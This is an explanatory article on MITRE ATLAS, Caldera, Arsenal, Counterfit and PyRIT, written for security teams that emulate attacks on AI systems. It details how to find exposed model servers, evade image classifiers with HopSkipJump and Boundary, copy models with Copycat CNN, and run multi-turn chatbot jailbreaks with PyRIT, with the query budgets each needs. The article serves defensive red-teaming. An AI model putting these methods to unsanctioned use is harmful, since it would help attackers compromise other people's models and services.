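# MITRE ATLAS tools: Arsenal, Caldera, Counterfit, the ATLAS data files and the Navigator

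## What the ATLAS tools are and how they fit together

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a free public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it with help from companies and universities. Security teams read the catalogue to learn how a system that contains AI could be attacked, and several open-source tools let them try some of these attacks. Caldera carries out mock attacks on a network. Arsenal adds attack steps from ATLAS to Caldera, and Microsoft's Counterfit supplies the attacks on AI models. The catalogue is also available as data files that programs can read, and the ATLAS Navigator displays it as a chart that teams can colour in and annotate.

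### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which MITRE (2026) describes as a common language for defenders. Both catalogues are matrices in which each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold or stealing data. The techniques listed under each tactic are ways of reaching that goal. Every technique has an identifier, and some have more specific forms called sub-techniques. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, an explainer from a security-training site, counts 16 tactics in the May 2026 release. Fourteen come from ATT&CK. ATLAS adds AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker becomes able to query a model or read its internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on the model.

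One technique under AI Attack Staging is Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* defines adversarial data as inputs modified to produce a desired effect in the target model. MITRE's example is an image that the model misclassifies but a person would still recognise. How an attacker finds the right modification depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate which small changes will shift the output most. Without the weights, the attacker can run a black-box attack, which uses only the model's answers to queries. The attacker can also build the input against a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one, or alter the input by hand. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, gives the ATLAS names for these four routes as White-Box Optimization, Black-Box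 Optimization, Black-Box Transfer and Manual Modification.

The same entry links to a mitigation, Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015). Mitigations in ATLAS are security concepts and classes of technology that can stop an attack from succeeding (MITRE, 2023), not products. Each case study describes an attack step by step and gives the technique for each step, so a defender can start from an incident, look up the techniques behind it and then find the defences.

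CyberDefenders retells one such case. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Looking for those inputs is an example of the ATLAS technique Craft Adversarial Data.

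CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, but in this one the attackers worked for the system's owner. MITRE's fact sheet describes the case studies more carefully, as both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Some cases do involve criminals. The fact sheet mentions losses of over $77 million after an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. The ATLAS matrix now has a filter that *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

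### Attacks around a model and attacks on it

An intruder might phish an employee's password, move from the employee's laptop to a server and copy a model file from the disk. This is an attack on the computers around the model, and the same steps could have taken a payroll database. The red team instead attacked the cloud-resource model through its own inputs and outputs. Good passwords and a well-patched server would not have stopped that attack if the team had permission to send queries.

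The older of these tools deal mainly with two attacks on the model itself, evasion and extraction. Evasion means getting a model to misclassify an input. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* gives the example of malware that slips past an AI-based virus detector, after which the attacker carries on with an ordinary intrusion. Extraction means copying a model by using its answers. The ATLAS text in the collection kept by MISP, an open project for sharing threat information, describes an attacker who repeatedly queries the victim's model, gathers the answers into a dataset and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. ATLAS also covers other attacks, including poisoned training data and instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads.

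Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that attackers combine traditional methods, such as phishing and moving laterally through a network, with attacks on the model. It also reported that stealing a model is usually a step towards evading it, as it was in the red team's case. The main argument for joining Caldera to Counterfit is that testing only the network or only the model leaves out part of what a real attacker would do.

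The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK has also become less clear. ATLAS began as a catalogue of attacks on AI, while ATT&CK covered other attacks. But MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for the October 2026 ATT&CK release, lists new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for enterprise systems. A team labelling an AI-related attack step now has reason to check both.

### The tools

Adversary emulation means testing defences by carrying out, with permission, only the steps that real attackers are known to take. Mikel Rodriguez, who then directed MITRE's work on AI, said in a 2020 interview for MITRE that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability "never get anywhere", and that red teams should instead work from real threats.

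Caldera automates this kind of test. MITRE built it as a central server with a web interface, and users can add functions through plugins. The user supplies test machines and chooses the attack steps, and Caldera returns a record of what each step did on each machine. MITRE's *Learning the terminology* defines the main terms. An agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a program on a test machine that checks in with the server at intervals and carries out the instructions it collects. An ability is one attack step, with the commands to run and a label for the technique they carry out. An adversary profile is an ordered set of abilities that imitates one attacker. A fact is a piece of information, such as a network address, that one ability finds and a later ability uses. An operation is a single run of an adversary profile against a group of agents.

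Caldera uses facts to chain steps together without a person typing in each result. The server reads the output of a finished ability, stores any facts in it, and holds back a later ability until it has the facts that ability needs.

Arsenal is the plugin that brings ATLAS into Caldera. MITRE's ATLAS team developed it with Microsoft. It takes input only from Caldera and adds a set of abilities with ATLAS labels and a few ready-made adversary profiles. The plugin's documentation, MITRE's *Arsenal*, describes ten abilities. Four gather information about the network, and three search a machine for model files or images. Another finds servers running TorchServe, a program that lets other software query a model at a web address, and another gains access to that address. Only the tenth, "Build and Attack a Custom CFTarget", attacks a model. So most of Arsenal concerns the computers around the model,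 and the attack on the model comes last. The documentation still uses the older tactic names "ML Model Access" and "ML Attack Staging", where the current matrix has "AI" instead of "ML".

That tenth ability starts Counterfit, Microsoft's command-line tool for attacking models. Microsoft's *Counterfit* describes it as an automation layer that puts several existing attack libraries under one interface. The user gives it a target and the name of an attack. A target, or CFTarget, is a short piece of code that defines how the attack sends inputs to a particular model and reads its outputs. Counterfit then runs the attack and produces a set of altered inputs and a log. When Arsenal starts the process, the model's address comes from a fact that an earlier reconnaissance ability collected.

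The ATLAS data files hold the catalogue. MITRE uses scripts to assemble them from source entries for each tactic, technique, mitigation and case study, and publishes the result on GitHub. The main file, ATLAS.yaml, contains all the ATLAS data, according to MITRE's guide to the files, which is reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The ATLAS website uses data from the same repository. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. Its GitHub page lists a newer project, the ATLAS Agent, an AI agent that answers questions about the catalogue and is unrelated to the agents in Caldera.

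The ATLAS Navigator is a web page that displays the matrix. MITRE adapted it from the ATT&CK Navigator, which does the same for the older ATT&CK catalogue. A user gives cells a colour, a comment or a score, then saves the result as a layer, a file that the Navigator can draw over the matrix later. Security Onion's *ATT&CK Navigator*, a page in the manual of a free network-monitoring platform, quotes the developers comparing the tool to what people were already doing in Excel. They suggest using it to show which techniques a team's defences cover, or to plan an exercise. The Navigator does not test anything, so a cell's colour shows only what a user chose.

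The table shows what passes between the tools. Almanac, in the last row, is a second Caldera plugin. MITRE's *CALDERA + ATLAS* packages it with Arsenal, Caldera and a practice environment.

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS data files | ATLAS website | Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies |
| ATLAS data files | Navigator | The same catalogue in STIX, and ready-made layers |
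| ATLAS | Arsenal | The technique labels on Arsenal's abilities |
| Arsenal | Caldera | Abilities and adversary profiles |
| Counterfit | Arsenal | Attacks on models, which one ability calls |
| Navigator | Caldera | The ATLAS matrix inside Caldera, through Almanac |

### From the Threat Matrix to Arsenal

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released on 22 October 2020 with 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that security analysts tended to see the danger as a future problem. The founders used the layout of ATT&CK so that those analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Not all of the founders thought the danger was urgent. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, said in a 2020 interview that the risks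 of AI were often overstated and that attackers typically try something else first.

Microsoft released Counterfit next, on 3 May 2021, a date inferred from Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021). The tool had started inside Microsoft as a collection of scripts, each for one model, and had grown into a general tool. It was already linked to the Threat Matrix two years before Arsenal appeared. In the release post, Microsoft wrote that its red team routinely used Counterfit to automate techniques from the matrix and replay them against the company's own AI services.

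MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to its release notes, *June 2021* (2021). In May 2026, CyberDefenders counted roughly 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

MITRE and Microsoft announced Arsenal on 2 March 2023. Its stated aim was to let security practitioners accurately emulate attacks on systems that contain machine learning "without having a deep background" in machine learning or AI (MITRE, 2023). Clancy gave a second reason, that existing automated tools suited researchers studying specific weaknesses in a model better than they suited people worried about what the model will face as part of a company network. Arsenal partly meets the stated aim, since a user can start an attack on a model from the same menu as a network scan, but the user still needs judgement. An attack designed for images will not run against a model that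 reads film reviews, and Microsoft's instructions for Counterfit leave it to the user to check that the attack suits the model.

The announcement also acknowledged that Arsenal had few adversary profiles and promised that both partners would keep adding techniques and profiles. The list of abilities and adversaries in the plugin's README is still dated June 2023. Arsenal never became a standard part of Caldera. A copy of the Caldera README at Ecosyste.ms lists it among the plugins that work but that the Caldera team does not maintain.

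In more recent work, Cunningham and Dotter describe code for emulating prompt injection attacks on organisations' chatbots, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a chatbot processes. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release that code and connect it to Caldera through new plugins. MITRE also announced in *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026) that it was contributing Caldera to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many open-source projects, and that it would stay involved in the development. The foundation's board minutes, in Apache Software Foundation's *Caldera* (2026), show that the code had moved to the foundation by June 2026 and that there was still no Apache release in August.

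## Running an emulated attack with Arsenal and Caldera

To try Arsenal, a team needs a Caldera server with the plugin installed, a machine to attack and an agent on that machine. MITRE packages these as caldera-atlas, so people can learn the tools without affecting their own systems.

### Setting up the practice environment

The package runs in Docker, which isolates each program in a container that behaves much like a small separate computer. The user downloads the caldera-atlas repository with the projects it links to, builds the Caldera container and starts it with the Arsenal and Almanac plugins. Caldera's web interface then opens in a browser on the same computer. The default username and password are both "admin". MITRE also supplies a demonstration script that does all of this in one step and starts a machine to attack.

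The machines to attack come from ML-Vulhub, a companion collection of scripts that create vulnerable AI services. Its first example imitates an AI developer's computer that an intruder has already broken into. From there the intruder can reach a private store of models and an internal model running on TorchServe. The target does not need to have a model, since MITRE points out that an attacker may only want to copy data or find out what hardware the victim has.

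After starting these containers, the user runs an agent on the developer's machine. MITRE's example uses Sandcat, Caldera's default agent. The exercise therefore begins after the break-in and does not test whether an email filter or a stronger login would have kept the intruder out.

Once the agent appears in Caldera's list, the user creates an operation and chooses a group of agents, an adversary profile and a planner, which is the module that selects what to run next. Caldera's *Basic Usage* also describes a manual mode, in which the user approves or discards each command before an agent runs it. This is slow, but it lets a beginner read every command first.

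The user can also write rules that limit which facts an operation may use. For example, one rule can block all network addresses and a later rule can allow those of the test network. If several rules match, Caldera follows the last one. But rules only apply to values that Caldera fills in. A script that works out its own list of addresses could still scan addresses that the rules block, so it is safer to isolate the test network as well.

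### How Caldera chooses the next step

The simplest planner, atomic, sends each agent one ability at a time, in the order the profile lists them. The batch planner sends every ability that already has the facts it needs and waits for all of them to finish. It then checks the profile again, since the results may supply facts that other abilities need. In Caldera's manual, *Basic Usage* gives atomic as the default and *How to Build Planners* gives batch, so it is best to select one explicitly.

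The command in an ability can contain named blanks, which Caldera fills with facts before sending the command to an agent. If it has several values for a blank, it creates a version of the command for each combination, so three addresses and two passwords would produce six versions. Each fact has a score, normally 1, and Caldera first runs the version whose facts have the highest total score. Caldera does not use facts with a score of 0.

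The user can also prepare a list of facts before the run, as Caldera's *Relationships* explains. A user who already knows a model's address could therefore enter it by hand instead of scanning for it.

Three MITRE researchers, Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, write in *CALDERA* (2022) that earlier versions of Caldera included goal-oriented planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen goal. This requires a formal description of what each ability needs and what it changes. MITRE's developers added abilities faster than they could write the descriptions, so the planners now supplied mostly work through a profile until nothing is left to run.

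The researchers acknowledge that this makes Caldera easy to distract. If a defender plants fake servers or passwords, a simple planner will keep trying them until none are left, which they call "a poor analogue to human adversaries". An Arsenal run can show that a known sequence of steps works on a network, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who notices a decoy and changes course.

### From a network scan to a model's address

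The ML Model Evader profile depends on facts more than the others do. Suppose its agent runs on a developer's machine at 172.18.0.5. One ability reads that address and the netmask, which shows the size of the local network. Another lists the network ports on which the machine is waiting for connections. A third pings the other machines on the network to see which are switched on, then scans those for open ports.

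Suppose the machine at 172.18.0.7 responds and has ports 8080 and 8081 open. PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API* lists these as TorchServe's default ports. The inference API, on port 8080, accepts inputs and returns predictions. A program can use the management API, on port 8081, to find out which models the server hosts.

The next ability, "Discover TorchServe API", looks for servers of this kind and stores their addresses and the names of their models as facts. One server may host several models. "ML Model Inference API Access" then matches each model to the address that accepts its inputs. For a model called "alexnet", that would be port 8080 on the same machine, followed by the path /predictions/alexnet. Caldera stores this address in the fact target.model_server.prediction_endpoint, which the last ability reads to tell Counterfit where to send its attack.

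This only works if the server's owner has left it open. By default, TorchServe accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so a scan from another computer would not find it. Recent versions also require a token, a kind of password for programs, according to the TorchServe developers. None of the abilities MITRE lists for Arsenal obtains a token. The practice attack therefore imitates a specific mistake, letting anyone on the network query an internal model server.

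Arsenal needs both APIs, so a defender can also interrupt the attack by blocking other machines from port 8081, which should stop Arsenal from learning which models exist. But an attacker who already knew a model's name could still send queries to port 8080.

### The three profiles

Arsenal comes with three adversary profiles, which MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* describes step by step. The table separates steps that could occur in any intrusion from those that involve AI.

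| Profile | Goal | Ordinary intrusion steps | Steps specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensormancer | Demonstrate attack steps that involve neural networks | Create a folder for stolen files, install Python and check its version, compress the folder, send it out | Look for graphics processors (GPUs), find and collect TensorFlow models, install TensorFlow, classify images |
| ML Model Thief | Steal model files | Search for files, create a folder, copy the files into it, compress it, send it out | The list of file types to search for |
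| ML Model Evader | Make a model give wrong answers | Read network addresses, list listening ports, scan other machines | Check for Counterfit, find TorchServe, get the prediction address, attack the model |

Tensormancer has eleven steps and takes its name from TensorFlow, an open-source library for building neural networks. It collects TensorFlow models and also installs the library on the victim's machine to run an image classifier on the pictures it finds there. An intruder could use the classifier to pick out the pictures worth stealing from a large collection.

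ML Model Thief has only five steps, and none requires knowledge of AI. It looks for files with endings such as .pth, .onnx and .pkl, then copies them to the Caldera server. This is ordinary file theft rather than extraction. The search list is outdated. It omits .safetensors and .gguf, two formats that developers now commonly use to share language models, so a team testing the theft of a model in either format would have to add it to the list.

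ML Model Evader has seven steps and is the only one of the profiles that attacks a working model. MITRE recommends running it against one of the first two ML-Vulhub examples.

MITRE says it mixes ordinary and AI-specific steps because AI models are "rarely stand-alone" and real attackers use both kinds of technique to reach their goals. The ordinary steps come from Stockpile, Caldera's standard collection of ATT&CK techniques, and the AI-specific ones come from Arsenal. ML Model Thief supports MITRE's argument, since an intruder who can copy a model file doesn't need a clever attack on the model.

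The mixture also tests different defences. A company that watches for large outgoing transfers might catch ML Model Thief with the tools it already has. The last step of ML Model Evader is harder to spot because it sends queries to a service built to answer them.

### When a run goes wrong

A missing fact can end an attack without any obvious error. If the scan finds no TorchServe server, Caldera has no address to give the later abilities, and the operation can finish without querying the model. A user who checks only whether the operation finished could mistake this for a successful defence.

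The downloadable operation report helps to tell the two apart. It lists the facts each agent collected and the abilities Caldera skipped, with a reason for each, such as "Wrong Platform" (Caldera's *Operation Results* gives the format). The user can also include the output of each command. When a chain breaks, the user can look for the first ability that ran but did not produce the expected fact.

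Other failures come from the setup. MITRE notes in Arsenal's README that some of the plugin's abilities and profiles need a sufficiently recent version of Stockpile. Stockpile supplies ordinary attack steps, the atomic and batch planners, and some of the checks that decide whether an ability may run, which are described in Caldera's *Requirements*. Caldera includes Stockpile by default, so an outdated copy is a more likely problem than a missing one.

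If an agent stops checking in for long enough, Caldera marks it as untrusted and gives it no new steps. Tensormancer downloads Python and TensorFlow during the run, so those steps will fail on a test network without internet access unless the user installs the software beforehand.

The ML Model Evader profile needs manual input, although MITRE calls the profiles autonomous. In ML-Vulhub's second example, the user has to add the profile's final ability by hand and choose which of the discovered models to attack. To attack another model, the user adds the ability again.

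The admin/admin login is for caldera-atlas. Caldera's own README, now at the Apache Software Foundation, gives red/admin for an ordinary installation and says that its Docker container creates new login details when it first starts. A user who follows the wrong instructions will not be able to log in. The larger danger is leaving a default password in place on a server that other people can reach.

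### Old software and a serious flaw

MITRE's instructions for caldera-atlas do not state which version of Caldera it installs or whether Arsenal works with Caldera 5, which has a new web interface, so users should check the server's version before relying on it. Arsenal's README asks for Ubuntu 18.04 or 20.04 and Python 3.7 or later, but Caldera now needs at least Python 3.10, which is newer than the version included with either system. Docker can avoid this mismatch by supplying its own Python, but anyone who adds Arsenal to an ordinary Caldera installation will have to resolve it.

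The version also matters for security. MITRE's *CVE-2025-27364* (2025), published that February, records a flaw in the part of Caldera that builds agents for download and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who can reach the Caldera server over the network can send it a specially written request without logging in, and the server will run commands hidden in that request.

The flaw affects every version up to 4.2.0, and 5.0.0 without the patch. Caldera's developers tell users to install 5.1.0 or later. Any copy of caldera-atlas that still contains a 2023 version of Caldera has the flaw, and changing the password will not fix it.

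The practice environment adds to the risk because it puts a deliberately vulnerable machine next to the server. Caldera's developers strongly advise against connecting any Caldera server to the internet, even a patched one, because Caldera has only basic security features. A reasonable setup would use a patched version, if Arsenal works with it, on a separate network with no real data.

TorchServe is also out of date. According to a notice on its repository, its developers no longer maintain it and plan no further security patches, and the owner archived the code on 7 August 2025. It can still serve as a practice target, where weaknesses do little harm, but new deployments will probably use something else. Arsenal's discovery ability is written to find TorchServe, so a team whose models run on other software would need to write its own version of that step.

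### Whether Arsenal is still current

Arsenal has changed little since its release year. Its last code change was on 7 August 2023, according to repository data that Ecosyste.ms collected in November 2024. Caldera's team does not maintain the plugin.

Caldera is better maintained. Its code history at the Apache Software Foundation shows release 5.3.0 in about April 2025 and steady security fixes in 2026. The move to Apache had a difficult start. In April 2026 one of the foundation's mentors for the project complained that its team would not use the public mailing lists, and suggested that it might be time to consider dropping the project. In June, according to the foundation's minutes, another mentor praised the team's progress. None of this work updates Arsenal, and each change to Caldera could break the plugin because nobody is adapting it.

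MITRE's newer work on emulation comes from Secure AI, a project that its Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The project team wrote guidance on emulating attacks on AI systems, and also wrote the prompt injection code that Cunningham and Dotter described in May 2026. The code is a set of playbooks for Ansible, a tool that runs a written list of tasks on one or more computers. The team chose this format so that users can switch between models.

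This would fill a large gap, since none of Arsenal's profiles attacks a chatbot. But Cunningham and Dotter gave no date for the planned release or the Caldera plugins, and it is unclear whether the code has since come out. The centre's plans for 2026 are broader. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) promises tools for emulating attacks and generating adversarial samples, with simulated environments for testing them.

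There is also little evidence of how useful Arsenal has been in practice. MITRE's documentation of the abilities and profiles includes examples from the practice environment but no results from a test of a real organisation's defences. Arsenal is still a convenient way to learn how an intrusion can lead to an attack on a model, but a team testing a current system will probably have to write some of the abilities itself.

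## Attacking a model with Counterfit and judging the result

When the ML Model Evader profile reaches its last step, Caldera has found a model's address, and Counterfit then attacks the model.

### How Counterfit connects an attack to a model

Counterfit takes its attacks from three libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supplies attacks on images and tables of numbers, TextAttack supplies attacks on text, and AugLy makes everyday edits such as cropping a picture or adding an emoji.

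A target contains the code that sends inputs to the model and reads its predictions. It also specifies the type of data the model accepts, the model's location, the size of its inputs and its possible output classes. The security blog post *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, from Embrace The Red, shows a target for an early version of Counterfit. The model classifies colour images of 128 by 128 pixels as "husky" or "not_husky". This target loads the model from a file on the tester's computer. The tester could use the same attack against the copy on the web, but would have to change the code that fetches predictions.

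The attack must also suit the target's type of data. HopSkipJump, for example, works on images and tables but not on text. Microsoft lists 19 attacks on text, 50 on images and 13 on tables, and some attacks appear in more than one list. Thirty-one of the image attacks are simple edits such as rotating or blurring. These edits test whether a model still works after ordinary changes, but they do not search for the change most likely to fool it.

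Some of the other attacks will not work on a remote model. DeepFool and the Carlini attack, for example, need detailed information from inside the model (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*).

### What Arsenal passes to Counterfit

Arsenal's ability "Build and Attack a Custom CFTarget" writes the target for the user. According to MITRE, it takes the prediction address that Caldera found, adds it to Counterfit's general template, and runs the attack. If Caldera has found several models, the ability builds a target for each. The user chooses which images to alter.

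The address does not show what kind of input a model takes. The attacks that Arsenal automates all work on images, so a team that finds a text classifier must write its own target and choose an attack from TextAttack.

The team should also check which machine runs Counterfit. The caldera-atlas package installs it on the Caldera server, but MITRE also provides for installing it on the victim's machine. The choice affects what a monitoring team sees, because the queries come from the machine that runs Counterfit. A real intruder on a developer's computer would probably query the model from there, so queries from the Caldera server make a less realistic test.

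Arsenal automates three attacks: HopSkipJump, Boundary and Copycat CNN.

### HopSkipJump step by step

HopSkipJump needs only the model's final answer, such as "cat", not a confidence score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, treat the attack as a search for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model's answer wrong. Every picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, and a boundary separates the pictures that the model calls "cat" from the rest. The attack looks for a point just across that boundary and as close as possible to the original picture.

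1. **Start from a wrong answer.** The attack mixes random noise into the original until the model no longer answers "cat". The result may be so noisy that a person would not recognise it either.
2. **Bisect towards the original.** The attack blends the noisy picture half and half with the original and queries the model. If the answer is still wrong, it tries a blend closer to the original. If the answer is "cat", it goes back towards the noise. Repeated halving leaves a picture just on the wrong side of the boundary.
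3. **Estimate a direction.** The attack makes many tiny random changes to this picture and queries the model after each one. The answers show which changes lead further away from "cat" and which lead back to it.
4. **Step and repeat.** The attack moves the picture in the estimated direction, halving the step until the answer is wrong, and then bisects towards the original again.

In step 3, each random change *u* counts as +1 if the answer stays wrong and −1 if it returns to "cat". The attack multiplies each change by its sign and takes the average over all *B* probes:

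$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here *x* is the current picture, δ is the size of the probes and φ is the sign. The final algorithm also subtracts the average sign, which makes the estimate steadier when the picture is not exactly on the boundary.

Step 4 moves away from "cat" so that the next bisection approaches the original picture from a different place, usually crossing the boundary nearer to it. Progress stops when no small move along the boundary would bring the picture closer to the original. Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges to such a point if it can use the exact direction, which a real attacker has to estimate. Even then, a different starting picture might have led to a smaller change.

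### How many queries an attack needs

Chen and colleagues use 100 probes in the first round and 100 × √t in round t, so the estimates improve as the attack goes on. Ten rounds need 100 × (√1 + √2 + … + √10), or about 2,250 probes.

Bisection adds 286 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. At that size, the paper's precision setting works out at 26 queries per bisection, and the attack bisects once in each of the ten rounds and once at the end. Testing the step takes at least one more query per round, which brings the total to about 2,550.

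At the time of the paper, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so an attack of this length would have taken less than a minute and a half. A per-minute limit would have to be much lower to stop it.

The number of queries depends on the attack's settings. One of Microsoft's tests of Counterfit starts HopSkipJump with 10 probes and caps each round at 100, presumably to save time. A tester who reports that a model resisted the attack should say how many queries the attack was allowed.

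The number of queries also determines how small the change can be. Chen and colleagues attacked 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer. The table converts their median distances into a typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 queries | After 20,000 queries |
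|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary, untargeted | 24.2 | 21.0 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |
| Boundary, targeted | 57.5 | 54.5 | 26.9 |

An attacker who only needs the model to be wrong can therefore succeed with a few thousand queries. Making the model give a chosen answer is much harder, and Chen and colleagues needed tens of thousands of queries to do it with imperceptible changes to these photographs.

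### Boundary and Copycat CNN

The Boundary attack is older and simpler. It also starts from a picture the model gets wrong, but then takes a random walk. At each step it moves slightly sideways and slightly towards the original, and keeps the new picture only if the model still gets it wrong. Brendel and colleagues tune the sideways moves so that about half of them succeed. If far fewer do, the attack takes smaller steps.

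Most of the difference in the table arises because the Boundary attack discards failed moves, while HopSkipJump uses them to estimate a direction. Both attacks search for the same weakness with the same information, so running Boundary after a successful HopSkipJump run adds little.

Copycat CNN copies the model rather than making it give a wrong answer, so in ATLAS terms it is extraction, not evasion. MITRE's page on the profiles still groups it with the other two as "black-box optimizers", and the profile's name, ML Model Evader, adds to the confusion.

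In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a Microsoft service that recognised emotions in faces. They sent it about 3.4 million pictures, most of them unrelated to the task, and used its answers as labels to train their copy. The queries cost $342 and took almost four days. The copy reached 97.3% of the service's accuracy on test photographs.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the service itself scored only 35.1% on those photographs and the copy 34.1%. Similar scores also don't prove that the two models make the same mistakes. A smaller experiment had a more worrying result. With only 65,660 pictures of faces, which cost $6.57 to label and took less than two hours, the copy scored 35.4%, slightly more than the service.

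A team that runs Copycat CNN should compare the copy's answers with the original model's on new inputs. The team also needs a large supply of images, because a poor copy made from a few sample images is almost no evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

### Judging an evasion run

Counterfit can print a success message after an attack has failed. Microsoft's notes for version 1.1.0 include a sample run of HopSkipJump against a classifier of satellite images. The attack could not find a misclassified image to start from, so it printed "attack failed", followed by "success: Attack completed". The second message meant only that the program had finished. Microsoft's automated test for this target checks for the word "success:", so it would count the failed attack as a pass. Anyone who starts Counterfit from Caldera should read the full output as well as the ability's status.

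One altered picture that fools the model shows that a weakness exists, but not how often the attack works. To estimate that, the tester needs to attack many inputs that the model originally classified correctly. If the attack works on 7 out of 10 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to about 60% to 79%.

The success rate also needs a limit on the size of the change. Without one, HopSkipJump would succeed almost every time, because the noisy picture it starts from already fools the model. Chen and colleagues count only the pictures that stay within a set distance of the original. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, about 70% of their attacks fooled the model within 1,000 queries without changing any colour value by more than 8 out of 255. The Boundary attack needed 20,000 queries to reach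 the same success rate.

Accuracy under attack is easier to explain to the model's owner than the success rate. It equals the original accuracy × (1 − success rate). If a model is right on 90% of inputs and the attack succeeds on 70% of the inputs it gets right, its accuracy falls to 27%.

An attacker may not be able to make even a small change to a model's input. Counterfit's sample model for credit-card fraud takes 30 numbers about each payment, and a thief may control only a few of them. In Microsoft's launch post for Counterfit, Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, called it vital to understand which attacks on a model's numerical inputs are possible in the real world. Someone who knows the business has to decide whether a payment altered by Counterfit could exist.

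A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was too weak. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against several defences on a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing the same maximum change to each pixel each time. Defensive distillation, which hides information that white-box attacks rely on, did not help much. The attack still succeeded on 86% of the images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Adversarial training, which means training the model on altered inputs, kept the success rate to 11% even with 50,000 queries. A team comparing two versions of a model should use the same inputs, limits and query budget for both.

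Finally, the tester records whether anyone noticed the attack, and when. HopSkipJump sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which a normal customer rarely does, and Chen and colleagues point out that a service could treat this pattern as fraud. On CIFAR-10, they could produce an untargeted adversarial picture in about 500 queries, so an alarm after 5,000 would be too late. The tester can compare the time of the alarm with Counterfit's log to see how far the attack had got. If the attack runs from Caldera, the same exercise can show whether the defenders noticed the earlier network scan.

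### Where Counterfit is still useful

Counterfit is most useful to a team that knows how to test networks but has never attacked a model. Once someone has written a target, the team can switch between compatible attacks without learning a new library each time. Several attacks need no information about how the model works, so a team that has permission and can send queries can test an outside supplier's model. Microsoft suggests repeating the same scans to create a baseline and check whether fixes have helped.

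But Counterfit is old. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the code, in March 2025, the latest change was from 4 October 2023. In April 2026 the project's page still listed version 1.1.0. Its installation instructions use Python 3.8, which has not received security fixes since October 2024. The caldera-atlas package gives Counterfit its own Python environment, so it doesn't have to use the same Python version as Caldera, but the libraries there will still be old. A researcher who needs a recent attack would do better to use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox directly.

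Counterfit's narrow range is a bigger limitation. Its attacks mainly target models that classify text, images or table rows, and none of the listed attacks is designed for a chatbot or an AI agent. HopSkipJump relies on a clear difference between a right and a wrong label, but a chatbot's answer is text, and a person or program has to judge whether it is harmful before an attack can use the result.

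### PyRIT for chatbots and AI agents

Microsoft built a separate tool for generative AI, the Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT). When it released PyRIT in February 2024, Microsoft (2024) wrote that Counterfit still had value for traditional models but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI. A chatbot test has to look for harmful or false content as well as security failures, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

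PyRIT also has targets, but it adds a scoring engine. The tester supplies a set of harmful requests, and a language model can write more. PyRIT sends these to the system, and another model or a classifier scores each reply. In a multi-turn attack, PyRIT uses the score to write its next message and continues until it reaches the tester's goal. It also stores the conversations so a person can read them later. In one test of a Copilot, Microsoft's red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks.

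Because answers to the same prompt can vary, a single successful prompt is weaker evidence than an altered picture that fools a classifier every time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper on Microsoft's experience, recommends testing at scale partly because it helps estimate how likely a failure is. The models that score the replies can also produce false positives, so Rubinlake's *PyRIT Valuta*, a consultancy's assessment, advises teams not to block a software release automatically on PyRIT's results.

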